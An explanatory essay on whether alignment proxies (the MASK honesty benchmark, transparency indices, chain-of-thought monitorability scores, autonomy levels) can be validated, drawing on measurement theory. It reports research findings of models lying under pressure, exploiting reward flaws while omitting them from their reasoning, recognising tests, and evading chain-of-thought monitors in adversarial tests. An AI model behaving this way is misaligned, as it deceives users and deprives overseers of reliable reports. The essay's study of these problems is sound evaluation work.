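# Can transparency ratings, autonomy indices and similar scores be validated as measures of AI alignment?

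## What a proxy for alignment is and what validating it means

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of that effort concerns dispositions, such as honesty or willingness to accept correction. Nobody can observe these dispositions directly, because a language model is a very large file of numbers that produces text, and no single reply shows how honest the model is in general. So developers, researchers and regulators measure something they can observe and use it as a substitute, called an operational proxy. Transparency ratings, for example, score how much a developer discloses or how well people can read a model's reasoning. Autonomy indices score how far an AI agent acts without human decisions, or how well an AI system supports its user's own agency. The most common proxies are safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test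 items with a scoring rule. Validating a proxy means gathering evidence that its scores mean what people take them to mean.

Social scientists have long faced this problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates it by comparing height with socioeconomic status. Each ruler reading of a person's height is the true height plus an error, $\hat h_n = h + \epsilon_n$, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on $h$. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a construct, an abstract property that researchers must infer from things like income, education and occupation. The simplest model sets status equal to income. Collecting more pay slips then improves the estimate of income but doesn't reduce the gap between income and status. The model still underestimates the status of an artist with a fortune and a small salary.

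### From honesty to a number

Honesty is a construct too. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more careful tests of it, and following that test from the property to the final claim shows how many choices go into one score.

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from one's belief $B$, intending the receiver to take $S$ as true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so the test treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure. This definition separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely states a false belief is inaccurate but honest, whereas many older "honesty" benchmarks only scored whether answers were correct. The definition covers false statements but deliberately leaves out omissions, so the test misses part of the construct for anyone who thinks honesty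 includes volunteering bad news.

There are 1,500 items, and the designers hold back 500 of them to detect overfitting. Each item contains a proposition with a checkable answer (such as the US poverty rate in 2020), a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and, in most cases, neutral questions about the same fact. The pressure prompts range from situations that make a known fact awkward to plain requests for disinformation. This range may be a weakness, because a model that writes a false press statement on request may be obeying its user rather than showing a readiness to deceive that user, and the total score combines the two.

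The testers ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model, the judge, then converts each free-text answer into a value that a program can compare. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic verdict agreed with the human one 86.4% of the time. That is about five examples for each of the 30 models tested, too few to show whether the judge misreads one model's style more often than another's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains that random errors are a problem of reliability and systematic errors a problem of validity. Random errors make a ranking of models less precise, while errors that consistently count against one model bias the ranking.

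The total honesty score is $1 - P(\text{Lie})$, the share of items on which the model did not lie. Evasive answers and items on which the model has no stable belief therefore raise the score. The table gives results from Ren and colleagues in percent, with the score calculated from the lie rates they report.

| Model | Explicitly honest | Lies | Honesty score | Lies at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
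| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 86.9 | 35.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 73.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 63.0 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 37.0 | 71.2 |

The tiny Llama model ranks first, although it gives an honest answer less than a third as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 73% of the items, the model evaded, refused or had no belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues recognised this problem and recomputed their results without the no-belief items. The finding that models trained with more computing power score lower on honesty then weakened on the single-run measure and disappeared on the ten-run measure.

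The last thing to validate is the claim based on the score. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, the announcement of MASK, calls the benchmark "only a first step". xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relied on it more heavily in its August 2025 risk management framework, which covers malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's misalignment criterion for deployment, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, and objects that the benchmark has almost no bearing on catastrophic misalignment. This objection concerns the inference drawn from the score, so it would stand even if every test item were perfect. Whether a model meets the threshold also depends heavily on the scoring rule, since GPT-4o passes when each item is run once but fails if a single lie in ten runs counts.

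### What counts as evidence

Reliability is the easiest property to check, because it only takes a repeat measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York schoolteacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching could hardly have changed that much. But a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists needed another concept to address that problem.

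In the 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what researchers should investigate before anyone publishes a psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the committee's new concept, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A tester may have a criterion, which is an independent standard against which to check the score. An employer who uses a block puzzle to select workers can see later who works well (predictive evidence), and a clinic can compare a questionnaire with diagnoses made at the same time (concurrent evidence). For something like a spelling test, the tester can define all the relevant tasks and sample from them (content evidence). Testers need construct validity when no criterion or list of tasks fully captures the quality they want to measure.

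Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. A researcher can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The researcher then finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the web of expected relations that gives a construct its meaning. When a prediction from the network fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and a single failure does not show which.

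They also doubted that any single coefficient could express construct validity, though data can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, about 36% is tentatively relevant. The relevant share therefore lies somewhere between 36% and 84%.

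Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and inspect all the correlations. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should not agree too well merely because they share a method (discriminant evidence). In one of their examples, which used 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated only .12 with the child's honesty score on a word-association test. Those ratings correlated .78 with the classmates' ratings of "school drive", nearly as high as the .80 reliability of the honesty ratings themselves, so the honesty ratings were repeatable but mostly reflected a general impression of the child.

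By this standard, the evidence for MASK is partial. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied after removing the pressure to lie, and its admissions matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. The two methods largely agree, but both rely on statements from the model whose honesty is in doubt. A comparison across models gives more independent support. Models that assign more value to honest outcomes when choosing between outcomes also lie less on MASK (a correlation of about −.52 with every item included). There is also discriminant evidence that MASK is not just a test of knowledge, since accuracy rises with training compute (.87) while the honesty score falls (−.60). The table suggests that part of this fall comes from small models that have no beliefs to contradict.

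Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into computing through the study of algorithmic fairness, and two of their cases apply directly here. Tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending often count arrests as crimes. Two such tools will tend to agree, but their agreement is little evidence that either is valid, because they share the same mistake. Hospital software that picked patients for extra care used expected cost as its proxy for need. Black and white patients with similar expected costs differed in health, because unequal access to care had held down what hospitals spent on Black patients. A developer who checked only how well the software forecast costs would have missed this. Seven years later, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity gets limited attention in AI evaluation, and Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high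 intelligence*, report that about half the benchmark papers they reviewed did not clearly define what they meant to measure.

### Validating the inference

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and the main professional bodies in educational and psychological testing now hold a similar view. The same score can support one conclusion but not another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) trace the broadest version of this view to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity and counted the consequences of using a test among the things to examine. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen object that this view undervalues usefulness, because a score that reliably predicts what a decision-maker cares about can be valid for that use even when nobody can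 say what it measures.

Salaudeen and colleagues largely side with Lissitz and Samuelsen, and their framework requires more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. They illustrate it with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim that a model answers such questions accurately requires evidence that the questions cover those fields and that the result holds for other questions of the same kind. A claim that the model answers graduate-level science questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA accuracy predicts performance on other measures, such as real graduate exams. The GPQA paper contains no such evidence. A claim of general reasoning ability requires all of this plus construct evidence, meaning agreement with other tests of reasoning and some way to tell reasoning from memorised knowledge.

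Claims about honesty can be ordered in the same way. The first is that a model contradicted its own neutral answers on 27% of these items. This is a claim about the items and the judge, and MASK supports it fairly well. Claiming that the model will lie about as often under pressure in a law office or a hospital requires a comparison with its behaviour there. "The model is honest" also covers the omissions that the definition left out. "The model is trustworthy" adds competence, security and whatever else trust depends on, and "the risk of losing control of this model is acceptable" is even further from what MASK measures. In setting its threshold, xAI went from the first claim to the last without evidence for those in between.

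Evidence for one version of a test does not automatically apply to the next. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate of lying and measures it on MASK's 1,000 public questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) keeps the definition but uses a modified version of the dataset, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a test named "MASK-Rectified". The revisions may well be improvements, but if the lie rate falls between cards, the cause could be a change in either the model or the questions. Cronbach and Meehl held that even a rescored test needs fresh data. In its later framework, xAI (2026) commits to regularly reviewing whether its benchmarks are adequate, including by comparing them with alternatives. Such comparisons provide convergent evidence, which has the same problem as the arrest-based risk tools if the alternatives share a flaw.

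### Why alignment is harder to measure than temperature

People disagree about what honesty is, whereas they agree on what arithmetic covers and have a settled theory of temperature. Ren and colleagues note that in 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model provides accurate and factual information, which is the conception of honesty that MASK's designers reject. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated the problem this causes, using aggressiveness as their example. If one researcher means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence that persuades the second that a test works persuades the first that it does not, so more data will not settle their disagreement.

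The rarity of some failures is a separate obstacle. Suppose a model does something seriously deceptive once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,500 conversations drawn from the same mix has about an 86% chance of containing no such case, while a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about a hundred. Testers use pressure prompts to make failures more frequent, but they then have to infer how the model behaves in ordinary use from how it behaves under contrived pressure.

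Temperature measurement also started from a rough criterion, because people could feel that some things were hotter than others. Mercury thermometers matched these judgments well enough to be taken seriously. They later proved more regular than touch, and the kinetic theory of gases explained why. Cronbach and Meehl call this process lifting ourselves by our bootstraps and regard it as legitimate. Alignment usually lacks a first rough criterion. The natural candidate is how a model behaves after release when nobody is checking, but any record of that behavior would omit successful deception.

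Finally, unlike the temperature of water, a model's behaviour can change because somebody wants a good score. Developers train against the behaviours they measure, and a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Some models can also recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Psychologists have faced milder forms of both problems. Cronbach and Meehl say that a test stays valid if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but that it was a poor measure of the ability if coaching raises only the score. They also list experiments in which the same people took a personality test twice, once told to answer truthfully and once told to look good to an employer. The more the scores changed, the less anyone could infer from them about how those people typically behaved.

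## Transparency ratings of developers and of models

In writing about AI, "transparency" refers to two separate properties. A developer is transparent when it publishes what it knows about its models, such as which data they were trained on and which tests they failed. A model is transparent when people can follow how it arrives at an answer, which with current systems mostly means reading the reasoning it writes out before it replies. One can exist without the other, since a company could publish every document it has about a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. People cite ratings of both as evidence about alignment.

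### How the disclosure index works

The best-known rating of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published the first edition in October 2023 and have since produced two more. The most recent, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. A separate survey, the AI Agent Index, records similar disclosures for AI agents.

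The team starts with 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an acceptable answer. The indicators fall into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company monitors that use.

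In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report covering all 100 indicators. The team wrote reports for six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using only what those companies had published. An AI agent ran the same search and found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The team added this material before scoring, but these omissions suggest that in earlier editions companies sometimes received a "no" only because nobody had found the relevant document.

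Two team members then independently score every indicator for every company, producing 1,300 pairs of judgments. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in earlier years. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because most of the answers were "no". Two scorers who each said "yes" at random 31% of the time, roughly the rate in the first round, would agree on 57% of the pairs. The actual agreement was about three quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which is decent reliability for judgments of this kind.

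Finally, the companies see their provisional scores and can reply. On average, they clarified, corrected or added information on 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. The final score is the number of indicators that a company satisfies.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No 2026 edition seems to exist yet. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still reported the 2025 figures in October 2026, and a 2026 journal paper by Wan and colleagues describes the 2025 edition.

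### What the sum can mean

Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing a training run's water use counts as much as publishing an evaluation of the model's risks. Equal weighting is reasonable for a general measure of disclosure, but using the score as evidence about alignment requires knowing how many of the points relate to alignment.

Fourteen indicators bear fairly directly on alignment. Five cover risks, five cover the measures a developer takes against those risks, and four cover how the developer wants the model to behave. Another 14 have some connection to alignment. They cover the risk thresholds for release, the stages and objectives of training, the instructions given to people who write training data, monitoring after release, and accountability inside the company, such as protection for whistleblowers. The other 72 deal with matters like carbon emissions, payment for licensed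 data, the company's largest customers and its monthly users. A few of these matter indirectly. For example, one concerns how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it, which affects how much any benchmark score means. No company satisfied that indicator. Some indicators could be classified differently, but alignment would remain a minor subject of the index under any sensible sorting.

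Wan and colleagues publish each company's results by group, so it's possible to recount the index using only the 14 most relevant indicators.

| Developer | All 100 indicators | The 14 on risks, mitigations and model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 13 |
| Writer | 72 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 6 |
| Amazon | 39 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 5 |
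| Meta | 31 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 3 |

Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, has about twice OpenAI's total score but satisfies only six of the 14 indicators, while OpenAI satisfies ten. The totals are misleading here partly because equal weighting doesn't give the domains equal influence on the total. Companies' scores vary most in the upstream domain, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, compared with 6.2 in the model domain, which contains the indicators on risks and mitigations. So a company's rank depends more on its disclosures about data and computing power than on its disclosures about risk.

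Even on the 14 relevant indicators, developers earn points for publishing information, whatever results it shows. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation partly by reporting that its model scored 0.87 for deception on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point with a score of 0.17. A point also doesn't establish that the developer's statement is true, which auditors would have to check.

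Individual indicators can be more useful than the total score, for example to a regulator who wants to know whether outsiders can check a developer's safety claims. Four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Three published evidence on whether their mitigations worked. Only IBM published a risk evaluation with the code and prompts needed to repeat it. The regulator could not learn these facts from a total score of 46 or 35.

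### The trend from 2023 to 2025

The fall from 58 to 41 followed a major change in the criteria. The headline in Exame treats the fall as a collapse, though the article advises caution because of that change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. The team reworked 36, wrote 55 new ones, and deliberately made some stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

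The set of companies changed as well. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by about 6 points, so roughly two thirds of the headline drop comes from the change in which companies the team scored. Among the nine, IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while Meta's fell by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 had a different cause. The indicators were the same in both years, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the first time. They disclosed information that hadn't been public before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In one sense this was real progress, but it also makes the average depend on how many companies agree to take part, and that number fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025.

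Comparing what one company disclosed about the same matter in both years gives firmer evidence of a decline, because it does not depend on the total score. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta described the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing comparable for Llama 4.

### Whether companies can buy a high score

Within days of the index's first edition, Lambert (2023) and three co-authors from the open-source AI community argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that it measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They estimated that a research project that releases its data, model and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30, although machine learning researchers regard these releases as the core of transparency. GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics",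 even though, in their view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made the model. They also objected to counting essays about possible harms as disclosure, arguing that a gun manufacturer doesn't become more transparent by handing out leaflets about firearm injuries.

All four critics disclose that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the openly released models in the index, or belonged to institutions involved in it. BLOOM-Z had scored well above the average of 37, but they thought it deserved 87. Some of their complaints were about fixable errors, such as overlooking information in the model's published paper. Wan and colleagues have since addressed several of the others. A developer that rents computing power can now get the point for energy use by naming the supplier that holds the figure. The team also reports how much scores changed after companies replied, as the critics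 had asked.

Their main objection was that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which companies hire staff to write documents that address each item on the checklist. Large companies would win and the documents would be worthless. Wan and colleagues concede part of this, writing that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in". Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Some of this gap could arise because the companies that declined to take part are more secretive. To check, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or a change log, where writing a report can't help. Participating companies satisfied 4.6 of these on average and the others 3.5. This ratio is much smaller than 54 to 25, which suggests that secrecy explains some of the gap and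 taking part explains a good deal of the rest. Thirteen companies and six indicators are too few to conclude much more.

The prediction about large companies has not held up. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have more staff and money than almost anyone, yet all ranked in the middle, and two much smaller companies came second and third. Willingness seems to matter more than wealth. There is some evidence of tailoring disclosures to the checklist, since almost every IBM disclosure copies the format of the team's example answers. But IBM's disclosures also contain real facts, as it is the only company that says who it licensed training data from, and one of two that say what their model cost to build (about $10 million in IBM's case).

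Whether this counts against the index depends on how one interprets the score. Under Cronbach and Meehl's criterion, coaching leaves a test valid if the pupil's schoolwork improves along with the score. If the index is meant to measure disclosure, a company that publishes more in order to score higher has become more transparent. Wan and colleagues say openly that they want this to happen, and they describe the index as both a measuring instrument and a mechanism for shaping companies. If the index is meant to measure good faith, which is how Lambert defines transparency, a company that learns to fill in the form has improved only its score. The same would be true for anyone who reads the score as a sign of aligned models, because even sincere disclosure about water use, for example, does not make a model more honest.

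### A second index, and how far the two agree

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) was published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the published score is the average of their grades.

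Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). The letter grades make small differences look larger. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but it ended only two hundredths of a point below the C+ boundary. Outsiders can't tell whether that difference is more than noise, because the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. For the same reason, they can't calculate how often the seven experts agree with each other, as they can for the scorers of the disclosure index.

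Eight companies appear in both indices.

| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Transparency index: risk indicators met | AI Safety Index: risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 3 of 5 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 1 of 5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 3 of 5 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | 1 of 5 | F |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 1 of 5 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | 0 of 5 | F |
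| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | 0 of 5 | F |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 0 of 5 | D− |

The rank correlation between the two totals is about .79, where 1 would mean the same order. It is limited as convergent evidence, because most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which take the top three places in both indices. Among the other five companies the rank correlation is .20. The two scores also share sources and subject matter, since both rely heavily on company documents and ten of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are about information sharing. Some of the disagreement may reflect real change, because the transparency index covers the companies' flagship models of May 2025 and the AI Safety Index uses evidence from a year later. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index.

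ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance, have the same problem. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six major rating agencies and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from .38 to .71, with an average of .54. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, where agencies looked at the same category in the same company and reached different results, accounted for 56% of it. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something that another leaves out, accounted for 38%, and differences in weighting for 6%.

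If two raters differ in scope, they may both be right about different things, and readers can choose the rating that covers what they care about. If they differ in measurement, at least one of them is measuring the category badly or they understand it differently, and averaging their ratings doesn't reveal which. Weighting accounts for only a small share of the disagreement, which suggests that arguments over how many points each topic deserves, a large part of the debate about such indices, often miss the main problem.

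The two AI indices differ in all of these ways. The AI Safety Index covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, for example, while the transparency index covers water. They also measure risk assessment differently, as the last two columns of the table show. Google, Meta and DeepSeek each satisfied one of the five disclosure indicators on risk, but the expert panel gave them a C+, a D+ and an F for risk assessment. The panel judged the quality of the assessments as well as their publication, and it had newer evidence. Still, someone who used these columns to judge how well a company assesses risk would reach quite different conclusions about Google depending on which column they chose.

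Berg and his colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it higher in each category. Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren did the same when they rated a classmate's honesty and drive almost as one trait. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index. It may be ahead in all five, or the reviewers' general opinion of the company may influence its grades. Publishing the reviewers' seven sets of grades, even without names, would let others estimate how much general opinion affects them.

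Neither index measures how models behave, though the AI Safety Index does take some benchmark results into account. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The panel's findings are another reason for caution about anything based on company statements. The Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge so far from commercial conduct that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

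### Whether a model's reasoning shows what drove its answer

One of the 100 disclosure indicators is whether users can see a model's chain of thought, the text it produces on the way to its answer. The developer earns that point by displaying the text. Determining whether the text is a true account of how the model reached its answer requires testing the model experimentally.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In some of the six types of hint, a user claimed to believe an answer or a visual pattern marked it. In others, the prompt contained the answer in a form that the model ought not to exploit, such as information obtained by unauthorised access. If a model chose the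 hinted answer only when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. The faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

Models sometimes change an answer for no particular reason, so the raw share needs a correction. Let $p$ be the rate at which a model switches to the hinted answer and $q$ the rate at which it switches to some other unhinted answer, on questions with $n$ options. Random switching should spread evenly over the options, so the share of switches that the hint really caused is about

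$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}.$$

Suppose a question has four options, and a model moves to the hinted answer 30% of the time and to the two remaining options a combined 4% of the time. Chance then accounts for about 2 of the 30 points, so $\alpha$ is about 28/30, or 0.93. The researchers divide the raw score by $\alpha$ to correct for answers that changed by chance, where there was no use of the hint to report.

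Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases that counted, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that a model ought not to exploit, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models were less faithful on the harder set of questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six artificial environments, each with a flaw that let them earn reward without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

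This is a much stronger test than any index of disclosures, because the researchers planted the cause themselves and so had something close to a criterion. It supports the conclusion that a chain of thought can omit something that decided the answer, and often does on questions like these. It doesn't show how often a reader would miss something serious. A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, but it might be unable to plan a long and complicated act of sabotage without writing out the steps. A low faithfulness score is therefore a good reason not to treat the chain of thought as a complete explanation, but a weaker reason to stop reading it for warning signs.

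### OpenAI's monitorability scores

Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the warning signs more directly in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A second model, the monitor, reads what the first model wrote and has to determine something about its behaviour. Sometimes the researchers alter the prompt, much as in the hint experiments, and the monitor has to tell whether the alteration made a difference. Other tests ask it how the model did a task, or whether the result has a particular property, such as a deliberate flaw. The score combines two rates:

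$$\text{monitorability} = \text{sensitivity} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

Sensitivity here is the share of the cases in question that the monitor catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of the other cases that it wrongly flags. The score is sensitivity multiplied by one minus the false alarm rate, so a monitor that catches 80% and wrongly flags 10% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but scores zero, because its false alarm rate is 100%. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.25.

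Guan and her colleagues found that monitors with access to the chain of thought generally did better than monitors given only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The score also depends on the monitor, since a better one might raise it without any change in the model. A transparency score therefore describes the combination of a model, a monitor and a set of tasks. Comparing two models requires using the same monitor and tasks, and keeping the length of reasoning constant.

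OpenAI reported a marked fall on these measures when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as substantial and reports it at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone does not explain it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card's description of two kinds of test. In the standard tests, the testers do not interfere with the signals the model gives the monitor. In the adversarial tests, they directly give the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Monitorability decreased in the standard tests, and the model could sometimes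 avoid detection in the adversarial ones. The standard results support claims about what a monitor would see in ordinary use, while the adversarial results support claims about what a model could hide if it had a motive. OpenAI says that its findings about evasion rest largely on the adversarial tests.

A related score, controllability, is easy to misinterpret. It measures the degree to which a model can shape its own chain of thought. According to Forkast, it rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra, which the article describes as an improvement. That may be true for someone who wants models to follow instructions, but it is bad news for someone who relies on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, because the model can also control what the monitor reads.

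All of these measures assume that the important reasoning takes place in text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next word. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until no human could read any of the steps. Part of such a shift would show up as a lower score on a monitorability test. But a chain of thought could stay clear and sensible while covering a shrinking share of the computation, and anyone who judged only its readability might see no problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought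 monitoring valuable but "fragile".

A model whose reasoning is easier to monitor is not necessarily better aligned. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, even though its reasoning is harder to monitor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought would raise fewer flags if the model misbehaved less, but also if it misbehaved as much and revealed less in its reasoning. The fall in monitorability makes the second explanation harder to rule out. OpenAI also found fewer unauthorised transactions and less data loss in simulated workplaces. These results help somewhat, because testers can see such behaviour without reading the model's reasoning. The halved flag count would be stronger evidence of better alignment if monitors that saw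 only Astra's actions had also produced it.

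## Autonomy indices for AI agents and for their users

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Some autonomy indices score the agent's independence, while others score how much it supports the user's agency. The same behaviour can raise one score and lower the other. For example, an agent that stops to ask its user a question scores lower for independence and higher for supporting the user.

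How often an agent consults people depends partly on how its developer set it up. It may also reflect the agent's respect for human control, which is an alignment property and the reason independence scores seem relevant to alignment.

### Levels by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

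| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises pages on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any step |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it needs a password, say, or a sign-off |
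| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

In this scheme, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it has to ask before every action, while a program that runs calculations all day without supervision has a high level even if its only tool is a calculator. How much damage an agent could do therefore depends on its tools as well as its autonomy level.

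Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is L5. If it falls short, a standby user gradually gives more help, first approving or rejecting its actions, then giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to get there.

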